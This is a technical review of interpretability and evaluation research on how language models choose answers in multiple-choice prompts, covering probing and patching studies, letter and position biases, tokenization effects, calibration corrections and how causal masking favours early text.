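Wong and colleagues examined the line break after each option and the text "Answer: (" at the end of the prompt. They used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has 28 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. They tested the models on 2,365 easy science questions from the ARC-Easy test and on a 100-question version of the colour task. Each prompt in that version includes a statement such as "This object is white", followed by a question about the object's colour. It doesn't mention corn or bananas, so the models could not rely on remembered colours.

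They first trained a linear probe on the line break after each option to predict whether the model would choose that option. The probe did poorly in early layers and well from the middle layers onward. They trained it only on science questions, because the colour questions already contain the right colour, which offers an easy shortcut. It still picked the right option in every colour question, from layer 12 in Llama and layer 20 in Qwen, so it was evidently detecting something more general than a repeated word.

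A second probe predicted which of the four options would win. At the line break after the last option, it did well in the middle layers, before the model had processed the word "Answer". At "Answer: (", it did poorly until the later layers, where it improved sharply.

The second probe could be detecting either the chosen option's letter or its position in the list, since the third option in the training data is always C. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while keeping the option texts in place, without retraining the probe. If the model chooses the third option and that option is now labeled A, a probe that detects position will still output C, while a probe that detects the letter will output A.

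At the end of the options, the probe's accuracy stayed high in the middle layers when Wong and colleagues scored it on the winner's place, but collapsed in every layer when they scored it on the winner's new letter. Near the answer the pattern reversed, and in late layers the probe predicted the letter almost perfectly. Wong and colleagues conclude that the model selects a winner soon after the last option and connects it to a letter later, close to where it answers.

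The probe could be detecting the winner's position in the list ("the third option") rather than its text ("white"). The test moved the letters but kept the texts in place, so the signal could already include an early preference for a position. The questions were also easy, so the model's choice and the right answer mostly coincided. This makes it hard to tell whether the probe detects what the model has chosen or what the evidence supports.

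Even so, the result changes how to interpret studies of the last token alone. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) applied the logit lens to the option letters at the answer position in four models. Accuracy stayed close to the 25% expected from random guessing until one particular layer, where it jumped. In Qwen3-4B, it rose from 26% to 87% at layer 25 on a test of common sense. They interpret the layer where the jump occurs as the one where the model commits to an answer.

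The jump may instead mark the layer where the answer first takes the form of a letter. The lens scored only the letters, so it would have missed a chosen option that the model stored as a position. The jump also came at nearly the same layer on every test, and further training did not move it, as one would expect of a general step that turns the chosen option into a symbol. Llama was an exception, with its jump at layer 18 on three tests and layer 23 on the hardest. Letters and ordinary digits produced a sharper jump than Roman numerals, which also suggests that the jump is tied to the symbols.

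If a model has a winner before it has a letter, it should sometimes lose the right answer on the way. Tulchinskii, Kushnareva and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found signs of this in models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They took one attention head, usually in a middle layer, and scored each option i by how well the query at the last token N matched the key at the end of that option's line, $t_i$:

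$$\text{score}_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i}$$

Tulchinskii and colleagues took the option with the highest score as the answer and ignored the letter the model would have produced. In LLaMA2-7B without worked examples in the prompt, this improved accuracy by 7% to 16% on four tests. On questions that only ask which option matches a given word, the gain was almost 60%, and accuracy was nearly perfect. The comparison somewhat favours the heads, because they usually picked the best head using labelled questions. With worked examples in the prompt, the advantage was smaller and sometimes disappeared, perhaps because the model learns from the examples how to answer with a letter.

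### What happens when researchers edit the signals

Wong and colleagues then tested whether the model uses what their probes could read. For each option, the first probe reduces the state at the line break to a single number, which is high when the option looks correct. They replaced just this number with its value from another run and left everything else in the state alone:

$$r_{\text{patched}} = r_{\text{corrupted}} + (s_{\text{clean}} - s_{\text{corrupted}})\, w$$

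Here r is the state, w is the probe's direction with length 1, and s is the state's value along that direction. Between the two prompts, two options, including the right one, swapped either their letters or their texts. Wong and colleagues transplanted the number either to the option with the same letter, so that the number from the old option A went to the new option A, or to the option with the same text. They also repeated every test by transplanting the whole state.

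The table gives the patching scores, where 1 means that the patch fully restored the first prompt's answer.

| What the patch replaced | How options were matched | Llama, letters swapped | Llama, texts swapped | Qwen, letters swapped | Qwen, texts swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness signal | By letter | 0.870 | 0.747 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| Correctness signal | By text | −0.01 | −0.281 | 0.047 | −0.003 |
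| Whole state | By letter | 0.937 | 0.178 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Whole state | By text | 1.02 | 0.702 | 0.760 | 0.713 |

Editing the correctness signal worked when the options matched by letter but had almost no useful effect when they matched by text. Wong and colleagues infer that the signal is tied to the letter and may help later attention find that letter. This seems at first to contradict their other result, that the winning option's letter cannot be read at the end of the options.

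The nurse question suggests a simpler explanation. Suppose the model gives reporting a high value and talking a low one in both prompts, though reporting is option A in the first and option B in the second. Matching by letter gives talking, the new option A, reporting's high value, and gives reporting talking's low value. If the model picks the option with the higher value and replies with its letter, it will now answer A, and the patch will score well. Matching by text gives reporting its value from the first prompt, which is close to its value in the second, so the answer stays the same.

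On this reading, the scores near zero are expected, because the signal means "this option is right" and isn't tied to any letter. The −0.281 in Llama remains unexplained. The high scores are then the more important finding. Changing one number at the end of each of two options moved Llama most of the way to the other answer and Qwen a little less than halfway, so the models do use some evaluation that they compute while processing the options.

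The whole-state results also suggest that an option's letter is already available at the end of its line. When the letters swapped and the options matched by text, the option "reporting" received its own earlier state from the same place in the list, and mainly the letter before it differed. This patch scored 1.02 in Llama and 0.760 in Qwen, so the transplanted state must have carried the old letter in a form that the model could use. When the texts swapped and the options matched by letter, the whole state scored 0.910 in Qwen but only 0.178 in Llama, which doesn't fit neatly. Wong and colleagues suspect that in Llama the transplanted state clashed with the surrounding text.

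Editing the second probe's signal, which indicates the overall winner, had a large effect only at the last token before the answer. The model may not need an earlier summary of the winner. If heads at the last token compare the options' line endings directly, as in the work of Tulchinskii and colleagues, then changing an individual option's evaluation should change the answer, but changing a summary stored elsewhere might not. This explanation would account for both of Wong and colleagues' patching results, but they did not test it.

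Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) report a similar mechanism in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave models factual questions with a passage arguing for a wrong option, and examined the cases in which the models switched to it. In Llama-3, one head in layer 17 had by far the largest effect. It copied whichever option it attended to, and a single feature in the states of the options largely determined which option that was. Persuasive keywords changed that feature, and changing it directly also changed the answer. They found the same mechanism in Qwen, Olmo and Gemma models. A head that strongly affects the choice may therefore not evaluate the options at all.

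### What "choose first, bind later" can still mean

The patching results suggest that a model evaluates each option as it reads the list and stores the evaluation near the option's letter. At the last token, it seems to compare the stored evaluations and retrieve the letter of the best one. The phrase "chooses an option and then finds its letter" implies a different process, in which the model settles on an option at the end of the list, keeps the result and later looks up its letter. The probe results fit that account, but the patching results do not support all of it.

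In that version, "first" and "later" partly refer to layer depth. Using different methods, Mueller and colleagues and Wiegreffe and colleagues found that, at the last token, the winning option's position is available in the middle layers and its letter in later ones. The model may make the final comparison only at the last token, even though it did most of the evaluation earlier in the text. It retrieves the winning letter late, but it may already have connected each option to its letter by the end of that option's line.

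The weaker version has most of the same implications for surface cues as the stronger one. In both, the model's evaluation of the options is separate from the letter it produces, so a cue could change one without the other. But in the weaker version, there is no single point after which the choice is fixed, so a late cue could affect the comparison of the options as well as the retrieval of the letter.

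### Putting the options before the question

A more basic objection is that, for some questions, a model cannot usefully mark each option as correct or incorrect while processing it. If a prompt asks which of four words is the odd one out, the model cannot usefully mark the first word, because the answer depends on the other three. The same limit applies to every option when a prompt lists the options before the question, because the states over the options then contain no information about the question.

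Models can often answer correctly even when the options come before the question. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored 98.6% on ARC-Easy with the question first and 91.8% with the options first. In that model and two smaller Llama models on simpler tasks, nearly the same attention heads contributed directly to the right letter under both layouts, and the top heads had the same order of importance. A model can't mark each option as right or wrong before it has read the question, so this overlap suggests that such marks are not the main mechanism when the question comes first.

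The first half of this argument is sound, and it rules out correctness marks as a complete explanation of how models answer multiple-choice questions. The evidence from the heads is less decisive, because a measure of direct contribution mostly picks out the last steps, such as copying the letter, which a model needs however it chose its answer. Two different ways of evaluating the options could easily feed the same correct-letter heads. The experiment also covered only Llama 3 models.

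Models also usually do worse when the options come before the information needed to judge them, as one would expect if they normally evaluate options as they process them. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) tests models on questions about a passage, placed either before or after the question and options. With the passage first, blocking attention from the options to the passage lowered average accuracy by 26.8 percentage points, to 42.5%, even though the last token could still attend to both. With the passage last, the options could not draw on it, and repeating them after the passage raised accuracy by 8.2 points.

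Models most likely evaluate options early when the prompt allows it and otherwise do more of the evaluation at the end. The balance may vary from question to question. The final comparison may matter more for a hard dilemma, where each option looks acceptable until compared with the other, than for a question about the colour of an object.

### Where a letter could still influence the choice

In the two-stage account, the selection hypothesis could be true of the step between finding the chosen option's position and producing its letter. A label bias, which is a preference for a symbol regardless of what it stands for, could change the answer at this step without changing how the model evaluates the options. Chinchilla has components that could contribute to such a bias. Some of its attention heads attend mostly to one fixed letter, whichever option is right, and many of its feed-forward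 layers strongly promote only one or two of the four letters.

But Wong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for label bias or position bias. They did not collect questions on which a model changes its answer when the letters change and check whether the readable winner stays the same. Their study therefore shows where a late bias could enter, but not that one does.

The results also do not exclude an early effect of the letters. In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the letters substantially rearranged the states at the letter positions, which seemed to mix an option's place in the list with its letter's rank in the alphabet. In Llama, the order of the list mattered more. A probe could still read the winner's place after the shuffle, which is evidence against a large effect of the letters on evaluation. But probe accuracy measures only which option wins, so it would miss any shift too small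 to change the winner on these easy questions.

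## Biases toward particular letters and answer tokens

Label bias is a model's preference for a letter regardless of the answer it stands for. It is the simplest form of the selection hypothesis. Researchers can measure it in a model's answers, look for the weights that produce it and try to remove it.

### How a preference for a letter enters the score

The logit for "A" is the dot product of the model's final vector and the part of the unembedding matrix that belongs to "A", here called $u_A$. The final vector is the sum of everything the layers have written at the last position. Suppose that some components write the same vector v there for every prompt, and call the rest of the sum h. Then

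$$\text{logit}_A = u_A \cdot (h + v) = u_A \cdot h + u_A \cdot v$$

Only the first term depends on the question. The second is a bonus that the letter A receives every time. (The equation leaves out the rescaling step before the unembedding, which makes the bonus vary a little between prompts.)

To isolate the letters in the nurse question, keep reporting first in the list and change only which option has the letter A. As before, the content favours reporting over talking by 0.5 logits and the letter A adds 0.8. Let d be the logit of talking's letter minus the logit of reporting's letter. With two options, the softmax gives

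$$P(\text{talking}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}$$

When talking is labeled A, d is −0.5 + 0.8 = 0.3, and the model chooses talking with probability 0.57. When reporting is labeled A, d is −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3, and the probability of choosing talking falls to 0.21. The mean of the two d values is the content difference, −0.5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.38.

The averaging has to use these differences in logits, also called log-odds. Averaging the two probabilities gives 0.39, which is close enough here, but with a letter bonus of 3 it would give 0.48, and the preference for reporting would almost disappear. A researcher who records only the chosen letter can't detect the preference at all, because the model answers A both times and so chooses each action once.

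Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini, a small open-weight model, what kind of energy a radiator gives off, and rotated the options heat, light, solar and electrical through the letters A to D. The model answered A all four times, so it was right only once. When heat was option B and electrical was option A, the model still gave heat 44% of the probability and electrical 56%.

Their rotations move an option's letter and its place together, so Phi-3-mini may favour either the letter A or the first option. *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) separates these two preferences in models that answer questions about images by comparing lists labeled A to D with lists labeled D to A. On easy and medium questions, Qwen2.5-VL-3B mildly favoured A even when A came last, so it preferred the letter itself. LLaVA-v1.5-13B was balanced on easy questions but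 chose A nearly three times too often on hard ones. A fixed bonus for A would produce that pattern if the options' content affects their scores less on hard questions.

On hard questions, Qwen's favourite became C in the normal list and D, which came first, in the reversed list. A constant bonus for each letter can't explain this, because it can't change the favourite as questions get harder. Either position must matter too, or the bonus must depend on the question.

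Training can make a model prefer particular letters. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) examines reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards a model for answers that a program verifies as correct. Qwen and Llama models trained on two-option questions chose A and B too often on a ten-option test whose right answers were spread evenly over ten letters. Models trained on ten-option questions used the letters almost evenly, and the original models were in between.

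### The space before the answer letter

Many tests end the prompt with "Answer:" and compare the logits of the option letters. Tokenizers usually have two tokens for each letter, one with a leading space and one without. An evaluator can end the prompt at the colon and score " A", or add a space after the colon and score "A". Published studies and standard testing software use both methods.

*Mind the Gap* (September 2025) compares putting the space before the answer letter in the prompt with making it part of the letter token, in 15 open-weight models. On MMLU, an exam with 14,042 questions in 57 subjects, every model did better when the space was part of the letter token, 13 of them significantly. The gains ranged from 0.1 to 2.5 percentage points, enough to change which model ranked first. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct beat Qwen 2.5 72B by 82.3% to 81.9% with the space in the prompt, but Qwen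 won by 83.2% to 82.6% with the space in the letter token.

The largest gap on any test was 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text places it on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but the full results show it on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, where accuracy rose from 63.3% to 75.0%.

The paper also varied the prompt for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU:

| Prompt | Space in the prompt | Space in the letter token | Gap in points |
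|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.47% | 63.93% | 2.46 |
| Five worked examples first | 63.90% | 65.78% | 1.88 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 69.64% | 70.11% | 0.47 |
| Options before the question | 44.52% | 48.02% | 3.50 |
| Space before each letter in the list | 61.89% | 63.25% | 1.36 |
| Options numbered 1 to 4 | 62.21% | 62.21% | 0 |

The numbered options are a control. Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit, so both conventions produce the same tokens, and the gap disappears.

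For letters, scoring " A" with a leading space works better than scoring "A", even though "A" is the token a model could copy from an ordinary list, where each letter starts a new line. Adding a leading space to the list letters makes " A" the matching token, but its advantage shrinks. Matching tokens therefore can't explain the gap. The cause is probably canonical tokenization. A tokenizer given "Answer: A" joins the space to the letter, so the model's training data rarely contains a separate space token followed by "A".

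The direct-answer result suggests that the difference arises in the readout, the last step that turns the model's state into a letter. Both prompts are identical up to the colon. Since attention only reaches backwards, the model's states over the question and the options are the same in every layer, and so is any evaluation stored there. The two conventions can differ only in what the model computes after that point and in which tokens the evaluator scores. The reasoning result fits this explanation, because a model that has written out its conclusion only needs to repeat the matching letter, and the remaining gap of 0.47 points is not statistically significant.

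But the model may do more at the last position than look up a letter. If it also compares the options there, an unusual token could disrupt that comparison as well, and written reasoning would fix that too. The accuracy figures can't distinguish these possibilities. A gap of 2.46 points means a net gain of about 345 right answers, but it doesn't show which letters gained or how many answers changed in each direction. A probe for the winning option at the last position could help. If the probe found the same winner under both conventions while the letter changed, the error would be in the lookup.

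### Looking for the weights that favour a letter

If a model is biased toward particular letters, some of its components must produce that bias. Four studies have searched for these components, mostly in models that are now outdated.

*UniBias* (Zhou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence for a preference without any context. A feed-forward layer adds up many stored vectors, each weighted according to the input. Zhou and colleagues passed the stored vectors of Llama 2 7B through the unembedding matrix without giving the model a prompt, and added up the logits for possible answer words. The vectors favoured "positive" over "negative", and the model also answered "positive" more often when it classified film reviews. Both differences were larger for "good" over "bad", while for "satisfied" and "disappointed" both favoured "disappointed". The same method showed a preference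 for "A" among option letters.

Zhou and colleagues also found an attention head that favoured the first option whether or not it was right. Since the first option is usually A, the two biases add up. To remove them, they switched off vectors and heads that favoured some answers and hardly responded to the input. On MMLU, switching off only the feed-forward vectors raised accuracy from 41.7% to 42.6%, while switching off only the heads raised it to 44.7%. So most of the improvement came from switching off components that read the prompt, rather than from removing the context-free preference.

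Li and Gao (2024), in *Anchored Answers*, found that all four versions of GPT-2 often answered A regardless of the question. GPT-2 Large chose A for 97.6% of the difficult science questions in ARC-Challenge whose right answer was a different letter. Using the logit lens, they traced the preference to a few feed-forward layers near the end of the model and to individual vectors stored in those layers. One such vector in GPT-2 Large promotes "A" and "An", and one in GPT-2 Medium promotes "a", "an" and "another". The preference for option A may therefore partly be a preference for a common English word. The last one or two layers pushed toward the right letter, but too weakly to reverse the effect of earlier layers.

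They then edited the stored vector v:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - u_A + 8\,u_{\text{right}}$$

The edit subtracts the direction for "A" and adds eight times the direction for the right letter. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on many tests, but the edit supplies the answer, so this doesn't show that GPT-2 already had it. Accuracy fell when the edit added a smaller multiple of the right letter's direction. A second experiment swapped a head's attention to "A" with its attention to the right letter, which also uses the answer key. In GPT-2 Medium, this swap corrected about 92% of errors on a simple task about names but only 24% on ARC-Challenge.

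Yang, Jian and Li (2025), in *Option Symbol Matters*, asked why a model's accuracy depends on the symbols that label the answer options. Mistral 7B scored 80.4% on a reading test with the letters A to D and 54.5% with the Roman numerals i to iv. In Llama 2 7B, they patched one attention head at a time from a run with different symbols and measured the change in the right answer's logit. The heads with the largest effects were in layers 15 to 25 of 32, and the two strongest attended mainly to the option symbols.

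Their correction moves each head's output v further from its average $\bar v$ over many questions and symbol sets:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \alpha\, e\, (v - \bar v)$$

Here e is larger for heads with a stronger effect, and α sets the overall strength. The method treats the average as bias and amplifies whatever is specific to the question.

Yang, Jian and Li attribute the bias to the heads' narrow focus on symbols. But models produce an answer letter through heads that attend to the right symbol and copy it, as Lieberum and colleagues found in Chinchilla. When Yang, Jian and Li switched off the 32 strongest heads, MMLU accuracy rose from 25.5% to 32.5% with Roman numerals but fell from 36.5% to 34.5% with A to D. The drop suggests that these heads also help the model answer correctly with ordinary letters. With Roman numerals, accuracy was close to guessing before the heads were switched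 off, so the model seems mainly to fail at symbol binding there.

In *Mitigating Selection Bias with Node Pruning and Auxiliary Options*, Choi, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave a model each question with its options in different orders. They then subtracted the model's average hidden state when it answered correctly from its average hidden state when it answered incorrectly. Averaged over 32 questions, this difference was largest in the final layers. They took this difference as the direction of the bias and set to zero the 32 rows of the unembedding matrix that interacted most with that direction.

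The depth in that result warrants some caution because each layer adds to the residual stream, so its vectors tend to grow longer with depth, and the differences between them can grow too. The model's state when it answers wrongly may also differ because it misjudged the content, so the direction may contain more than letter bias.

| Study | Model | Where | Change to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
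| Zhou and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Feed-forward vectors and heads across layers | Switch off biased components | MMLU: 41.7% to 44.8% |
| Li and Gao | GPT-2 Large | Feed-forward layer 34 of 36, counting from zero | Edit one vector, using the right letter | ARC-Challenge questions wrongly answered A: 0% to 96.7% |
| Yang, Jian and Li | Llama 2 7B | Heads, strongest in layers 15 to 25 | Shift the outputs of 32 heads | MMLU: 36.5% to 38.1% with A to D, 25.5% to 35.9% with i to iv |
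| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Unembedding matrix | Set 32 rows to zero | ARC-Challenge: 52.3% to 56.7% |
| Choi and colleagues | Mistral 7B Instruct | Unembedding matrix | Set 32 rows to zero | ARC-Challenge: 67.4% to 67.2% |

Apart from the edit that uses the answer key and the recovery on Roman numerals, the gains are a few points at most. A simple prompt change improved Llama 3's accuracy more than pruning did. When Choi and colleagues added an "I don't know" option and then took the model's top choice among the other options, accuracy rose from 52.3% to 60.7%.

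The search methods are also more likely to find late components. Projecting vectors through the unembedding matrix identifies components that write a letter directly to the output, but it would miss an early component that made the model evaluate "Report it" more favourably because of the letter in front of it. These studies therefore show that models contain components that can raise a letter's score late in the computation, but they don't rule out an earlier effect on evaluation.

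### Subtracting the bias from the answers

An older approach, which takes less compute, corrects the model's scores without changing the model. Contextual calibration, from 2021, estimates the bias with a content-free prompt. The researcher replaces the question with "N/A", records the probability of each answer, and divides the probabilities for real questions by these values. If a content-free version of the nurse prompt gave A 69% and B 31%, the log-odds would be 0.8, the same as the letter bonus in the worked example. Dividing by these probabilities would remove the bonus and leave the content difference of 0.5.

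This works only if the model has the same bias on an empty question as on a real one. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, compared the method with a correction based on real questions. They averaged each answer's log-probability over 100 questions, with every answer correct equally often, and subtracted that average from that answer's score on new questions. On yes-or-no questions about short stories, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B improved from 59.0% to 70.8% with the content-free prompt and to 87.9% with the correction from real questions.

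Subtracting the same number from every "yes" score only moves the point at which the model switches between answers. It adds no information about any particular story, so the scores must already have separated most true statements from false ones, and a bias toward one word hid the difference, as the selection hypothesis predicts.

On four-option exam questions, the content-free prompt lowered the same model's accuracy by 9.5 to 14.0 points, depending on the subject area, and made its choice of letters far more uneven. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points. Using the average from real questions instead changed accuracy by less than a point in both versions. There was therefore little letter bias to remove, and the content-free prompt had introduced some.

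Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction estimated in one setting works in another. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the original accuracy gain and the original bias reduction. Only 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, and 10% of those between related models or between prompt formats. A model's letter bonus is therefore not fixed, so researchers can't measure it once and subtract it everywhere.

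A model's letter preference may not even be constant within one test. Ok and colleagues applied PriDe, a method that estimates letter preferences from a few questions by rotating their answer options through every position, to a large set of open-weight models. The correction reduced the average difference in accuracy between putting every right answer at the best letter and putting it at the worst from 16.7 points to 9.6. But the share of questions whose answer changed with the rotation hardly moved, because about 3.5% of questions became stable and 2.7% became unstable.

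If every question received the same letter bonus, an exact correction would stop all of these changes, apart from ties. PriDe's estimates may be inexact, the bonus may differ between questions, or something other than a letter bonus may change the answers. Ok and colleagues did not separate these causes. They also added artificial letter preferences to the models' logits, and PriDe removed most of them. As they point out, this shows that PriDe can correct an additive preference, but it does not show that the models' own preferences are additive.

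On moral questions, a correction can therefore make a model choose A and B equally often across a hundred dilemmas while its verdict on the nurse still depends on the letters. Swapping the letters within each dilemma would reveal that. It also avoids the assumption behind Bhatt and Ivanova's average that each answer should be right equally often. An exam can be designed to meet this condition, but a set of dilemmas may have no right answers to balance. If reporting always had the letter A, the correction could remove a real preference for reporting along with the letter bias.

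Some recent closed models show little sign of bias toward particular letters. Ok and colleagues gave gpt-6.1-sol, gpt-6-luna and gpt-5.6-terra 535 MMLU questions, each with the options in four rotated orders. A conservative statistical test detected no uneven use of letters in any of the three, but it did detect uneven use in nearly two fifths of the pairings of an open-weight model with a benchmark. For two of the three closed models, repeating the same prompt changed answers about as often as reordering the options. However, a bias too small to affect answers to exam questions could still decide a dilemma in which the options are nearly tied.

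### When one answer has several wordings

If a model answers in words, one answer can lose because its probability is divided among several wordings. Suppose a model replies "Report it" with probability 0.20, "Tell the supervisor" with 0.15, "Inform the manager" with 0.10, and "Talk to the colleague" with 0.30. The most likely single reply is "Talk to the colleague", although the three wordings for reporting add up to 0.45. Researchers call this surface form competition. It can make a model appear to prefer an action that has one standard wording.

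Option letters avoid most of this problem, but a small version of it remains because " A" and "A" are different tokens. Bhatt and Ivanova add the probabilities of both tokens, as one would for two wordings of the same answer. Choi and colleagues add the logits instead, which amounts to multiplying the probabilities, so a letter needs a good score in both forms. The answer a model appears to prefer can depend on which rule the evaluator uses. If the forms of A have logits of 5 and −3, and those of B have 3 and 1, adding probabilities makes A about 6.5 times as likely as B, but adding logits gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 4.

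### First-token choices and written answers

The letter with the highest score may also differ from the answer the model would write. In a chat, a model might usually start its reply to the nurse question with "I", as in "I would report it", leaving only 3% of the probability for A and B together. A first-token test ignores the other 97% and rescales the probabilities of the two letters to add up to 1, so its result describes a reply the model would rarely give.

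In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues reported that the first-token probabilities of instruction-tuned models do not match their text answers. In another paper that year, they argued that these models' text answers are more robust than first-token tests suggest. Both papers concern models that are now old, and the newer evidence is indirect. *Mind the Gap* cites this work but doesn't measure the mismatch, and its prompts for instruction-tuned models reduce it by starting the reply with "Answer:".

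Ok and colleagues compared first-token choices, short written answers and answers after step-by-step reasoning on the same combinations of model and benchmark. With all three methods, less accurate models tended to spread their changed answers less evenly over the letters. The correlations between accuracy and unevenness were −0.40, −0.46 and −0.42, respectively. Uneven use of letters is therefore not just a product of first-token scoring. But two methods can have similar correlations and still disagree on many individual questions, so it remains unclear how often they disagree in current models. Closed models are harder to check because their developers don't release the full set of next-token logits.

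Written answers also need a rule for finding the choice. When a model reasoned step by step, Ok and colleagues took its last explicit answer or, if there was none, the last option letter that stood alone. Such a rule can misread a reply, but it starts from what the model wrote. Using the written reply matters more for dilemmas than for exams, because the reply can reject both options or make its choice depend on whether the colleague has made the same error before, and a first-token test would record all such replies as A or B.

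## Biases toward the place of an option in the list

Position bias is a model's preference for an option because of its place in the list. In an ordinary list, each label always has the same place, so position bias can't be distinguished from label bias. In *PageRecall* (2026), a study of question answering from scientific literature, a system chose D, the last option, on 22 of 50 multiple-choice questions.

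The order of options can have a large effect even when there are only two. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) examines experiments in which language models chose between texts by people and texts by models. Across 27 runs, order decided between 8% and 84% of the choices, with a median of 40%.

### Moving the text, the letter and the place separately

To separate the two biases, a researcher has to vary an option's place and letter independently, which gives four versions of the nurse question. Let e be the lead that reporting has over talking because of its content, p the bonus for being listed first, and b the bonus for being labeled A. The last column uses the invented values e = 0.5, p = 0.6 and b = 0.2.

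| List | Lead of reporting | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A. Report it, B. Talk to the colleague first | e + p + b | 1.3 |
| B. Report it, A. Talk to the colleague first | e + p − b | 0.9 |
| B. Talk to the colleague first, A. Report it | e − p + b | 0.1 |
| A. Talk to the colleague first, B. Report it | e − p − b | −0.3 |

The usual test swaps the texts and keeps A at the top, so it compares only the top and bottom rows. Their leads of 1.3 and −0.3 show that p and b add up to 0.8, but not how much each contributes. If the effects add, all four rows together are enough to separate p from b. The average lead across the four rows is 0.5, which is e. Reporting leads by 1.1 on average when it comes first and by −0.1 when it comes second, and p is half the difference, or 0.6.

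To isolate the effect of position, researchers can also remove the option letters or the differences in content. *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) removed the letters and scored the answer texts, and option order still affected three families of vision-language models. *Maya a1* (2026) used lists of identical options, so any difference in score must come from an option's position in the list.

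Studies disagree about whether an option's position or its symbol biases models more. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for cultural values, cites a 2024 study that attributed most of the effect to the option symbols. It also cites an experiment by Brucks and Toubia with 32 versions of each prompt, in which GPT-4 chose the same slot up to 91.67% of the time.

In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested the symbols on an exam for Ukrainian judges. The models saw four options but no question, so they had to either guess or recognise which option sounded like real law. For 400 exam items, Ovcharov put the right option in each of the four places in turn. If a model ignored the content, its accuracy with the right option in a given place would equal how often it chose that place, so the four accuracies would add up to 1.

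Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the last option 45.0% of the time and the first 7.7%. Its accuracy was 12.2% when the right option came first and 65.0% when it came last. If the model had chosen by position alone, its accuracies for the four positions would have added up to 1. They added up to 1.43, so it was also using the content of the options. GPT-5.6 chose the four positions almost equally often, and its accuracies added up to 2.01.

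Ovcharov then replaced the Latin letters with Cyrillic letters or digits. Sonnet chose the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. It chose the last option 41.5%, 47.7% and 31.0% of the time, in the same order. Ovcharov concludes that the bias is "positional first and token-dependent second". The rates for the first option fit this conclusion well, but the rate for the last option was almost 17 points lower with digits than with Cyrillic letters, which is a substantial symbol effect. All three sets of symbols also ran in their normal order, so avoiding the first symbol of any series would produce the same results as avoiding the first place.

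In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5 to 160 numbered options. On a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, three models made between 46% and 81% of their choices from the first fifth of the list, although the right answers were spread evenly. To separate the effect of position from that of numbering, they reversed the numbers so that the earliest options had the highest ones. The models' choices still moved toward the front as the lists grew, so a preference for low numbers can't explain the result. Combining answers from shuffled lists raised accuracy by about 20 points at 160 options.

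Lin and colleagues also inserted the right answer at different places among the same wrong ones. The later it came, the less often it displaced the option the model had favoured when the right answer was absent. They describe this as early preferences becoming hard to overturn, which suggests that a model commits to an option while it reads. But the same result would occur if the model had a bias toward earlier options that weakened steadily down the list. They acknowledge that their experiments describe behaviour and don't fully explain its causes.

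The two studies find biases in opposite directions. When Ovcharov hid the question and kept the published order, 12 of 13 models chose the first option less than a quarter of the time, although it was right in 29% of cases. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, chose it 92% of the time and also favoured early options in Lin and colleagues' tests. The direction of the bias therefore depends at least partly on the model, so the architecture that all these models share can't fully explain it.

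### Why order can matter before the model answers

When the nurse prompt lists "Report it" first, the model's states over those words can draw on the question but not on the second option. Its states over "Talk to the colleague first" can draw on "Report it" in every layer, so the model can process talking as an alternative to reporting. The last token then draws on both options. Reversing the order lets the model process reporting as an alternative to talking instead. The model may therefore store a different evaluation of the same action depending on the order, well before it produces a letter.

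Order can also affect the model's choice through positional encodings, which give attention information about where tokens are, including how far each option is from the answer. An attention head at the last token could also favour whichever option comes first.

Some designs prevent the order of the options from affecting the answer. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (2026) describes tree attention, in which an option's tokens can attend to the question and to earlier tokens of the same option, but not to other options. Every option also starts at the same position. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) tests a similar layout in a decision model on 270 questions, each with 12 options shown in 24 random orders. The base model answered 31% of the questions correctly in some orders and wrongly in others. Fine-tuning reduced this share to 11%, and the layout that isolates the options reduced it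 to zero. *A, B, C, or Stable?* (2026) cites a related method that left language models' accuracy essentially unchanged.

These designs remove both attention between options and differences in position, so they don't show which one caused the order effect. The model in *Rigel-Ladon* is an encoder, a type of network in which tokens can usually attend in both directions. Order effects can therefore arise even when tokens aren't limited to attending to earlier text.

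### How masking favours early text

Researchers call the rule that attention only reaches backwards causal masking. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, a mathematical analysis led from MIT, showed how it can favour early text whatever the text says. They studied a simplified network with one attention head per layer, no feed-forward layers and no residual stream. Each layer replaces the states X with

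$$X^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} X^{(t)} W_V^{(t)}$$

where A contains the attention weights and $W_V$ transforms the states. Multiplying the attention matrices of all layers gives the influence of each original token on each final state.

Suppose each of three tokens spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens. After one layer, each token has a third of the influence on the last token's state. In the second layer, the last token attends to all three states from the first layer. The first token is part of all three and the last token is part of only one, so the shares of the first, second and third tokens become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. After a third layer, they are 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04.

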